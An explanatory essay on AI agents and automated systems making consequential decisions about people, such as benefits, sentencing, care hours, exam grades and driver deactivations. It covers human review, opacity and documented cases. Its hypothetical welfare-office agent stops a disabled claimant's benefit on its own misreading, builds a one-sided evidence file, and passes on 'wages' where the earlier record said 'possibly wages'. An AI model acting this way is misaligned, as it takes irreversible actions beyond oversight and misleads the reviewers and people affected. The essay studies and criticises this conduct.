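# AI agents that make life-changing decisions without human review or explanation

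## Consequential decisions, AI agents and the argument for human review

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which visa application needs a closer look or whether a welfare payment continues. Governments and companies did this with fixed rules and statistical scores long before current AI. They can now also hand a whole case to an AI agent, which gathers the evidence, reaches a conclusion and acts on it. The question is whether they should do so when the decision can change someone's life, no person has checked it and nobody can accurately explain it.

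A consequential decision is one that grants, refuses or removes something that strongly affects a person's freedom, health, education, income or prospects. A judge makes one when choosing between prison and probation, and a clinic makes one when deciding which patient sees a doctor today and which goes home. Other examples are giving an exam grade that keeps a student out of university, ending a disability benefit and rejecting a job application. Film recommendations fall outside the definition, and so does spam filtering, unless the filter blocks something like a job offer. The boundary is vague and statutes draw it in different places, but the clear cases are enough to state the argument for human review.

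### What an agent does that a score does not

COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that American courts use, only returns a score. It estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend from his criminal history and demographic data, and a judge decides what to do with the estimate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recounts that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score in sentencing in *State v. Loomis*, provided that it came with written warnings about its limits and did not determine the sentence.

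An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems, whereas traditional software mostly follows a fixed path. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising a report by the UK's data protection regulator, describes agents as combining language capabilities with tools, memory and adaptive decision-making, which lets them complete open-ended tasks with limited human direction.

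Simpler software can also make decisions without human review. A bank can automatically reject every applicant whose credit score is below a cut-off, without any employee seeing the file. But the bank sets the inputs, formula and cut-off in advance, so an auditor could write them down before the first application arrives. An agent chooses its evidence as it works. It may open one record because of something it found in another, and it has to interpret free text, for which there is no set cut-off. An auditor therefore can't list in advance the steps the agent will take to reach a decision.

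In one hypothetical case, a welfare office tells an agent to find benefit claimants with undeclared income. The agent reads a disabled woman's bank records and messages, notices regular transfers from one person, and concludes that she has undeclared paid work. It stops her benefit in the payment system and sends her a letter. The agent may be right, but the transfers could also come from a sister who pays her back for shopping.

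The case is invented. The law firm Howes Percival reports that government bodies and healthcare providers are exploring agents for routine tasks, which are less consequential than stopping a disabled person's income. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), which regulates data protection in the UK, quotes its executive director William Malcolm as expecting agents to make decisions and act independently when paying for goods, booking flights and helping with household finances. However, an agent that books flights uses much the same technology as one that stops benefits, and the main difference is which systems it may write to.

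### Where the people sit

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, the agent drafts an order to stop a benefit and a caseworker signs it. With a human on the loop, the agent stops the benefit itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the decision takes effect without anyone approving or watching it.

A right of appeal does not change which of these categories a decision belongs to. Online platforms in the EU can remove a post by algorithm, and Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, notes that the Digital Services Act involves qualified staff only afterwards. Later review may be tolerable for a deleted post, but a claimant who wins her appeal after three months has still gone without the money for that time.

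Organisations can also stop reviewing AI decisions without ever choosing to. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, places diagnostic systems on a spectrum. At the far end, a clinic treats the system's output as final. Short of that, staff may act on outputs without mandatory review, typically because of workflow or infrastructure pressures. A clinician who reviews and endorses an output remains accountable for it. The paper argues that where no review happens, "by design or by default", accountability becomes unclear and the patient has no recourse. Review can lapse by default when, for example, a clinic's policy requires a doctor's review but no doctor is there that day.

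*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a finer classification, based on five roles that an agent's user can have. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The right-hand column below applies the five roles to the welfare office.

| Role of the user | How the work is divided | In the welfare office |
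|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | A caseworker investigates the claim and has the agent add up the transfers |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time | The agent goes through the bank records while the caseworker telephones the claimant |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts; the user gives feedback and direction, possibly with no means of taking over | The agent asks the caseworker how the office treats money from relatives |
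| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles it cannot resolve, credentials, or sign-off on consequential actions | The agent prepares the stop order and waits for a signature |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read its logs and switch it off | The agent stops the benefit and sends the letter; the caseworker can read about it in the log |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy in this sense from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent has more agency when it has more tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while one that can stop payments but must ask first has a lot of agency and little autonomy. This distinction leads to their main claim that autonomy is a design decision. In their example, a research task on the economic impact of generative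 AI, the agent has the same model and tools at all five levels of autonomy. The welfare office can therefore adopt a more capable model without making its caseworkers observers, and if they become observers, somebody chose or allowed it.

The five roles do not fit neatly with the idea of a human in the loop. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI system, so a chain of agents could have an approver at every link and no human anywhere. Even a human approver sees only what the agent brings to her, and Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the agent treats stopping a benefit as routine, no one is asked to approve it. An observer cannot correct an individual case, since her only control is a switch that halts all of the agent's activity. The claimant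 has no role, because she is neither the user nor the developer. She can learn from the agent's level of autonomy how closely the office is involved, but not whether anyone will listen to her.

Even a person in the right position to review decisions may not do much good. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. A caseworker who signs two hundred stop orders in a morning is technically in the loop but is not meaningfully reviewing them.

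### Three sources of opacity

Both the reviewer and the claimant will want to know why the agent decided as it did. A decision is opaque when the affected person, the operator or both cannot find out the reasons for it. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarises.

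One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The firm that built the benefit agent may guard the agent's instructions as a trade secret, or the office may withhold them so that fraudsters cannot adapt. COMPAS is also opaque because of secrecy. Rost points out that anyone with statistical training could assess the tool if its owner opened it to inspection.

Another source of opacity is lack of technical knowledge. Even if the office hands over the code and the complete log, the claimant probably lacks the specialist skill to read them, and the caseworker may lack it too. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which draws on Burrell, argues that opacity can depend on the user as much as on the system, because something understandable in principle can be opaque in practice to the person who has to use it. The paper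 adds that "illiteracy" is too narrow a word for the practical limits people have. Lack of time would be an obvious example, since a caseworker who needs an afternoon to follow the log may have only ten minutes.

The last source is the scale and complexity of learned models. A learned model produces its output by mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions, which is not how people reason. Even an expert who can see every number inside the model may find nothing she recognises as a reason.

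Burrell separated the sources because they call for different remedies. Besold and Uckelman regard secrecy as difficult to solve, and sometimes not worth solving, but expect that systems with a built-in capacity to explain themselves could deal with the other two. Rost considers secrecy the easy case because ordinary law can require disclosure or access for auditors, either of which removes it. These views are partly compatible, since a disclosure duty is simple to write down but a vendor with a valuable trade secret will fight it. Besold and Uckelman's optimism about built-in explanations is more doubtful because it dates from 2018, before language models worked as agents.

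The benefit agent can be opaque in all three ways at once, and the claimant may not even know what information it used. Burrell observed that this is often true of people affected by an algorithm. If the letter says only that the office has found undeclared income, the woman may not learn that an agent read her messages.

### The argument in premises

The case for review and explanation can be set out like this:

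1. Some decisions do grave harm that is hard to reverse.
2. AI agents will sometimes decide them wrongly or unfairly.
3. Without review, the errors take effect and spread.
4. Without a faithful explanation, people cannot find the errors or contest them.
5. Review and explanation correct enough errors to justify their cost.

Therefore, nobody should leave such decisions unreviewed and unexplained.

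An explanation here is a statement of why a particular person received a particular decision, which requires more than a general description of the system. It is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the decision, rather than a reason that only sounds right. Contestation is a challenge by the affected person that has a real chance of changing the decision.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, although people disagree about how many decisions it covers. Premise 2 is also modest, because the word "sometimes" means that even an agent that outperforms the average caseworker satisfies it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) discusses decisions based on incorrect information about a person and decisions that neglect a further fact that would have overturned them. The benefit agent could make either of these ordinary mistakes, by reading a stranger's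 account or by never discovering that the claimant has a sister. Premise 2 does not compare agents with human officials, who also make mistakes, but that comparison comes up in premise 5.

The first half of premise 3 is close to true by definition, since an unreviewed decision takes effect without anybody stopping it. The dispute is over whether errors "spread". Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. An opponent can reply that human review is only one way to catch them. The office could add automatic error checks, cap the number of benefits an agent may stop in a day, or bar it from suspending any benefit until the claimant has had two weeks to respond. Whether such measures work as well as human review is an empirical question.

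Philosophers and computer scientists argue most about premise 4. One argument for it is that an unfaithful explanation can misdirect an appeal. If the letter cites the bank transfers when a misread message was actually the deciding factor, the claimant will spend her appeal on the transfers. An empty explanation is little better. Besold and Uckelman compare telling a loan applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" with telling a child "because I said so", because both give a reason of a sort but no insight into how the decision was made.

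Against it, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that almost everyone names contestability as a goal of explanation, but few have spelled out how an explanation is supposed to enable it. Information can also be useful without explaining the decision. If the claimant learned that the model was very uncertain about her case, she would have a good argument for overturning the decision, though she would know nothing more about its grounds. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* supports a similar point, because the evidence it describes concerns the person. Proof that the transfers were repayments defeats the charge of undeclared income whatever the model computed. She needs to know that the transfers are the issue, but she doesn't need a faithful account of the whole decision. An office could also find errors without any explanation from the agent, by having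 caseworkers decide a random sample of cases again from scratch and counting the disagreements. So the "cannot" in premise 4 looks too strong, and the remaining question is how much harder contestation becomes without a faithful explanation.

Human review does not always simplify matters for the claimant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that when a machine recommends and a person decides, a claimant who wants to contest the result must understand both how the machine reached its recommendation and how the person interpreted it.

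The argument depends most on premise 5, and the dispute about it is mainly factual. The EU's own data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), endorses human oversight conditionally. Its checklist on human intervention advises that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design, and that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight than low-risk processing. Verfassungsblog is more sceptical and asks whether a human presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic, with little power to correct anything. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp decisions. Psychologists call the underlying tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny "automation bias". Feng and colleagues also suggest that one might be able to show that intervention makes results worse in some scenarios, for instance where the information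 is too complex for the user to follow and she introduces errors the agent would have avoided. They still think that the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further and opposes developing such agents.

Checking every stop order also takes caseworkers away from processing new claims, and the people waiting on those claims are short of money too.

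The premises also do not all support the same conclusion. Premise 3 is about review and premise 4 is about explanation, and either could be false even if the other is true. Someone who rejects premise 4 can still demand that a caseworker review every decision to stop a person's benefits. That demand can be dropped by those who think reviewers mostly rubber-stamp decisions, and they can insist instead on an explanation good enough for the claimant to use in challenging the decision.

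All five premises concern errors, but some defenders of review would not base their case on errors. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" and draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people accept decisions when they feel they have a voice in the process, are treated neutrally and respectfully, and receive explanations they can understand. If an agent never made a mistake, premise 2 would be false and the argument would fail, but the woman whose benefit it correctly stopped might still think that someone owed her a reason.

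## What happened when automated decisions harmed people

The disabled claimant and her welfare office are invented, but courts, regulators and public inquiries have investigated real decisions much like the one made about her. Six cases are documented well enough to show what the software calculated, whether anybody checked the result and what happened to the people affected. They are relevant to premises 1 and 2, that some decisions do grave harm and that AI agents will get some of them wrong.

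### A secret score in a Wisconsin courtroom

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, a corrections officer wrote a background report on him and attached his COMPAS results.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state supreme court's opinion on Loomis's appeal, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) describes his risk assessment results as three bars on a scale of one to ten. The bars showed his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending, and all three were high. The software used his criminal file and an interview, and compared him with people who had similar histories. Loomis could check the inputs because the printout listed 21 questions with his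 answers, including 12 earlier arrests. Neither he nor the judge could find out how the software weighed them, because the developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis contended that the software treated gender as a risk factor, while the state replied that it only compared men with other men. Bradley attributed this disagreement to the secrecy around the method.

A human judge decided Loomis's case, telling him that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Yet the background report included an instruction that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long.

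At a later hearing the judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. The supreme court accepted this and found that he had given COMPAS little or no weight. That is hard to reconcile with what he said at sentencing, and a judge may not know how much a score influenced him. Still, Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. So the case doesn't establish that the score made Loomis's sentence any harsher. But the judge had cited the score as a reason, and neither Loomis nor the court could examine how it was calculated.

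Loomis's sentence stood, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. For later defendants, Bradley ruled that judges must give independent reasons for a sentence. Judges now receive written cautions with COMPAS scores, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

*State v. Loomis*, a 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that these cautions will probably change little. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about racial disparity does not learn how serious those questions are, so cannot tell how much to discount the score. The comment also points to anchoring, the tendency for an available number to pull later judgements towards it. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wanted sentencing courts to set out a meaningful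 process of reasoning on the record. She also admitted that her court had struggled to understand the tool.

The evidence on the tool's accuracy was mixed. Bradley cites a New York study that found it satisfactory and a 2007 California study in which researchers could not recommend it for individuals. A second California study in 2010 called it reliable, although only the general scale, not the violence scale, met the conventional standard. ProPublica journalists examined the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that, among those who did not reoffend, the tool had marked Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

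Part of that dispute comes from arithmetic. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do. A given score then implies the same chance of reoffending in either group. Suppose also that 50 out of 100 people in group A score high, compared with 20 out of 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 30 | 12 |
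| High score, do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Low score, reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

These invented numbers show how a tool can be equally accurate for both groups by one standard but, by another, three times as harsh on people in one group who do not reoffend. When recorded reoffending differs between groups, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards. Someone has to choose which one it meets, and a judge looking at three bars would not know that anyone had made that choice.

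### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and set their weekly hours of care using her own judgement. After that, the nurse still visited, but she completed a questionnaire of more than 280 items. An algorithm used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, which determined their hours. The nurse could not change the result.

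In a 2018 investigation of the system for The Verge, Colin Lecher described how Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help getting out of bed and using the toilet, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Her condition had not improved, and the only change anyone could identify for her was the method of deciding her hours. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, began collecting absurd results, including one in which an assessor had recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee.

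De Liban's lawsuits also exposed mistakes in the software. The vendor had installed a version that didn't properly account for diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, mostly too few. When the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, the people suing had lost 43% of their hours on average.

The state had a case for using a formula, since nurses with discretion may give different hours of care to two people with the same needs, and a formula treats them alike. Some people's hours also went up. But the same consistency means that if a formula underestimates the needs of people with cerebral palsy, they all get too few hours.

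In 2018 a county judge struck the system down because the state had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The ruling was not based on the miscoded diagnoses, so the state might have kept using the algorithm, errors included, for longer if it had held a proper consultation. The state later replaced the system.

### Exam grades without exams

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. In England, teachers sent in the grade they expected each student to get and ranked their students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, worried that teachers would be too generous, so it built a statistical model to correct their grades.

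For most classes, the model took the distribution of grades that a school's students had received in a subject over the previous three years and adjusted it for the new students' earlier exam results. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If one in ten of a school's history students had usually got an A, and the new group had similar earlier exam results, about one in ten would get an A again. The model did not use teachers' predicted grades for larger classes, but it kept them unchanged for very small ones because there was too little data to adjust them reliably.

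An excellent student could therefore miss a top grade because earlier students at her school had rarely earned one. Private schools benefited from the exception for small classes, which are more common there. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

On 13 August 2020 students received their A-level results, the grades on which English universities base admission. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, or roughly 280,000, and some students lost university places that morning. Each student received only a letter grade, but Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages the same day, from which a patient reader could have worked out why a particular grade had fallen. The explanation would have been almost entirely about the school's past results rather than the student's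 work.

Whether people reviewed these grades depends on what counts as review. The ICO recorded at the time that Ofqual did not consider the grading to be automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. But the teachers supplied the inputs, and nobody compared a student's final grade with her actual work before the grade took effect.

The fault became clear within hours because students all got their results at the same time and could compare them. Four days later the government let students keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. This raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to 38%, which made it harder for universities to tell applicants apart, a problem Ofqual had built the model to prevent.

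### Two benefit systems that invented income

Unemployment benefits often depend on what a person earned in a particular week or fortnight, while tax offices and employers may report earnings over a quarter or a year. Benefit offices in Michigan and Australia averaged the reported earnings across the shorter periods, then accused people of hiding income they had not earned in those periods.

An Australian student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while she is on benefits. The tax office has only her total for the year, A$13,000. The software divides that total evenly across 26 fortnights, so it calculates A$500 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. The method is only reliable for people whose pay never changes, and they rarely need unemployment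 benefits.

Michigan's MiDAS system ran in this form from October 2013 to August 2015. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, sometimes after spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, the system entered a finding of fraud. The notice accused her of deliberately misleading the agency but did not give the facts behind the accusation. She had to repay the benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

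Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern and sued in 2015. The agency's own review, completed in 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings. The software alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. Employees had played some part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44%. This suggests that human involvement reduced errors, although staff may have handled a different kind of case, and 44% is still an appalling error rate for accusations of fraud. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022, after some claimants had gone bankrupt, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

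Australia's Robodebt scheme was much larger. From 2015 the government used income averaging to look for overpaid benefits, and it soon removed most of the staff checks that had limited such reviews to about 20,000 a year. At its height the system sent about 20,000 letters in a week. Recipients had to disprove the discrepancy it had found, which could mean finding payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. Those who did not respond got a debt based on their average income. The letters asked people to confirm their income but did not make clear that a wrong answer, or no answer, would lead to averaging.

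Finding this fault did not require examining a complicated model. Lawyers in the responsible department had advised in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so his rulings stayed unpublished, and it kept using the method on everyone else. It conceded only in November 2019, when a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former recipient, reached the Federal Court.

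Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people, according to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021. The government cancelled the debts, repaid the money it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, called it "crude and cruel" in her 2023 report. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

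### Uber's driver deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber for conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), the AP found that software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and automatically deactivated accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or a rating that was too low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, says the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions this serious when software alone makes them.

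Uber drivers could be flagged for fraud for taking an apparently needless detour or accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to a Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, carried by CNA. Both can have innocent explanations. A driver may leave the usual route because of a closed road, for example, and location data alone may not show why. The suspension was temporary, but the driver earned nothing from Uber while it lasted. The Dutch regulator, the AP, also found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

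Drivers had to do a lot of work to expose this. Swissinfo's *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'* follows Brahim Ben Ali, a former Uber driver from near Lille. He could not understand why other drivers earned more than he did, so he asked for his data to find out how the app worked. He says Uber refused his requests or met them only in part. In 2019 he organised protests, and Uber then disconnected him, he says without an explanation. He suspected an algorithm had made the decision and turned to France's data protection authority. He later worked with Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician whose Geneva association helps platform workers obtain their records. Dehaye says he pressed the company for months. A French human rights group filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the fine came six years later.

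Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, which may have been far more common. The AP has published no count of its own, according to PPC Land's *dutch regulator fines uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), so nobody outside Uber can say how many drivers lost income.

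Uber's replies are not entirely consistent. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's statement that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Uber has also said that it ended the fraud process in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (Nairametrics, 2026). It now promises human review and a way to dispute suspensions. The AP accepts that the violations have stopped.

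Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, records no final court decision, and the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reported no development beyond the appeal on 4 November. A court may still reduce the fine or side with Uber on the permanent deactivations. Drivers would not receive any of the fine. Ben Ali, Dehaye and about 19,000 drivers are preparing a collective action, and those bringing a separate action in the Netherlands claim to represent around 240,000. Those numbers include drivers with wider complaints about Uber's use of their data, so they don't show how many drivers Uber deactivated.

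### Sorting the cases

The table below sorts the cases by whether a person reviewed each decision before it took effect, and whether the organisation making the decision could have explained to the affected person at the time how the calculation worked, even if it never did.

| | The organisation could have explained the logic | It could not |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reviewed the decision** | MiDAS, the findings with some staff involvement | Loomis |
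| **Nobody reviewed the decision** | Robodebt; the 2020 exam grades; MiDAS, the fully automated findings; Uber's ratings deactivations, on the AP's account | Arkansas home care |

Some of these placements are debatable. The designer of the Arkansas algorithm could have explained it, but beneficiaries asked the nurses who delivered its results, and the nurses could not. "Some staff involvement" in Michigan may have fallen well short of meaningful review. Uber's fraud flags are missing because the public record does not show how the software produced them. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, neither Uber nor the regulator had published the full decision.

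Most of the documented harm came from systems whose logic was simple but where no one looked at the individual case. A clerk could have explained Robodebt's averaging in two sentences, and an official with ten minutes and a set of payslips could have seen that a particular debt was false. So a rule that only required decision software to be understandable would not have stopped Robodebt. Stating the calculation in the letters might have helped, since recipients would have known to send fortnightly payslips. But lawyers and a tribunal member understood the flaw, and the government still continued the scheme for years.

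Loomis had a judge, a lawyer and two rounds of appeal, and still could not test the score. His case is the clearest example of opacity here, although its harm is the least certain. Both his case and the Michigan findings that staff had handled are reasons not to assume that human involvement is a sufficient safeguard.

### What this means for premises 1 and 2

The cases strongly support premise 1. People lost their wages, their university places or the help they needed to get out of bed. The harms varied more in how hard they were to reverse. The government restored A-level grades in four days, and a brief Uber suspension might cost a driver one evening's fares. Missed home care, however, could not be made up later. Michigan and Australia could refund money, but often years later, and a refund does not undo a bankruptcy or a suicide.

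Support for premise 2 is less direct, because none of the six cases involved an AI agent built on a language model. Most of the software applied fixed rules or statistics, and people chose the worst of those rules. Officials decided to treat an unanswered letter as an admission, and they kept averaging income after lawyers had objected. An agent might avoid some of these mistakes. It could read a student's payslips and notice that she had lost her job in June, which Robodebt's formula could not do. It could also make new mistakes, such as misunderstanding a message, and it might efficiently carry out an office's instruction to treat silence as guilt. Still, premise 2 is only that agents will sometimes be wrong, and missing records, miscoded diagnoses and bad instructions can cause errors in an agent's decisions as well as a formula's results.

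The six cases can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because courts, newspapers and public inquiries rarely examine systems that work correctly. Michigan's review comes closest to an error rate, but it covered only people whom the agency had already accused of fraud. The cases also don't show that officials working without software would have done better. Before Arkansas adopted its algorithm, nurses set care hours by judgement, and nobody audited their mistakes in the same way.

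## How errors spread when an agent decides alone

Without review, errors take effect and spread (premise 3). An error can spread because one agent repeats it for thousands of people, because an early mistake in a case leads to later ones, or because every institution a person turns to makes the same mistake about her.

### A million benefit claims

Suppose an agent checks a million benefit claims for fraud and stops the benefit whenever it flags a claim. One claim in a hundred is fraudulent. The agent flags 90% of the fraudulent claims, but it also flags 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented only to show the structure of the problem.

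| | Agent stops the benefit | Agent keeps paying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 people who lose their benefit committed fraud, or about 15%. The agent correctly clears 95% of honest claimants, but there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one. Even if it flagged only 1% of honest claims, it would stop 9,900 honest people's benefits, more than the 9,000 frauds it catches.

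If 10% of the wrongly flagged people appeal and 80% of those win, the office restores 3,960 benefits and leaves 45,540 honest people without theirs. An appeal rate of 10% is plausible because a claimant has to receive the letter, understand it and have the energy to fight it.

Office managers who counted successful appeals would see 3,960 reversals out of 58,500 stopped benefits. They might conclude that about 7% of the agent's stop decisions are wrong, when the real figure is about 85%.

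Caseworkers with the same error rates would also make 49,500 mistakes. But they would need a long time to get through a million claims, and someone might notice the pattern before they finished. The government removed that limit from Robodebt when it cut most of the staff checks.

Some safeguards take less work than reviewing every case. If caseworkers accurately re-decided a random sample of 200 flagged claims, they would find about 170 honest claimants, and the office would know within days that something was badly wrong. A daily cap on stopped benefits would be less useful, because it would slow the damage without revealing it. But the office would learn from the sample only how often the agent is wrong. To find out which of the other 58,300 people are honest, someone would still have to review their cases.

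### Mistakes within a long case

To decide one claim, an agent may need 20 steps, such as finding the right account, reading each statement and matching names to payments. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the agent gets all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). With 100 steps, this falls to about 37%.

Errors are independent if a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, treats this calculation as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law. It concludes that long tasks tend to end either fine or catastrophically off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the failures.

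Errors are not independent when one mistake causes another. If the benefit agent wrongly writes in its notes at step 4 that the claimant has undeclared work, it may read every later transfer as wages. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates how common it is from a manual analysis of failed attempts on three tests of agents. On GAIA, which asks questions that require web searches and other tools, roughly 20% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. The figure was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. These figures are rough because judging which steps in such tasks are correct is partly subjective.

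Errors are also not independent when some cases are much harder than others. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims of 20 steps each and makes 200 errors in total, which is again 99% reliability per step. If the errors fall at random, about 180 claims contain at least one. If they occur ten at a time in claims with unusual paperwork, only 20 claims contain errors, but people with unusual lives bear all of them. These people might include a claimant with three part-time jobs, or one whose sister handles her money.

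Agents can also catch their own mistakes. If the benefit agent noticed and fixed half of them in time, the 82% would rise to about 90%. It is more likely to catch a mistake when something signals it. A payment system returns an error message if the agent enters an account number that doesn't exist, but nothing alerts the agent when it mistakes a sister's repayments for wages.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) blames many failures on agents losing track of what they have done and found out. It proposes software that divides a task into stages and independently audits each one. In the welfare office, a separate check would have to confirm that the transfers were wages before the agent could rely on that conclusion. Such checks matter more as tasks get longer. The paper cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of task advanced agents can complete has recently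 doubled about every four months, but it adds that being able to work for longer does not by itself make an agent reliable.

### What an agent adds to a score

A credit score may be wrong, but a bank can have someone review it before refusing an applicant, because the score is a single number produced at one moment. An agent's decision may have no single point for review because it can form over several steps. The benefit agent partly settles the outcome when it chooses which accounts to open, and again when it labels the transfers. When it then asks for permission to stop the payment, the caseworker sees a conclusion and the evidence the agent collected for it.

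That evidence can be one-sided. An agent investigating a claimant for undeclared work may search her messages for "shift" and "wages" but never for her sister's name. The file would then make the case look stronger than it is, and a caseworker who read only the file would probably agree with the agent.

Several agents may also share the work, with one extracting the transactions, another classifying them and a third writing the letter. If the classifying agent records "possibly wages" and the next agent shortens this to "wages", the letter will omit the uncertainty. *The Horizon Gap* cites an argument that research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals has not kept up with failures caused by how agents interact rather than by any one agent.

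An agent can act directly on accounts, so its mistakes reach other systems quickly. If it wrongly stops a woman's benefit, her rent payment may fail, and her landlord's software may report the arrears to a credit agency. A lender's agent could later treat the arrears as independent evidence that she is unreliable. Restoring her benefit would not remove the arrears from her credit record.

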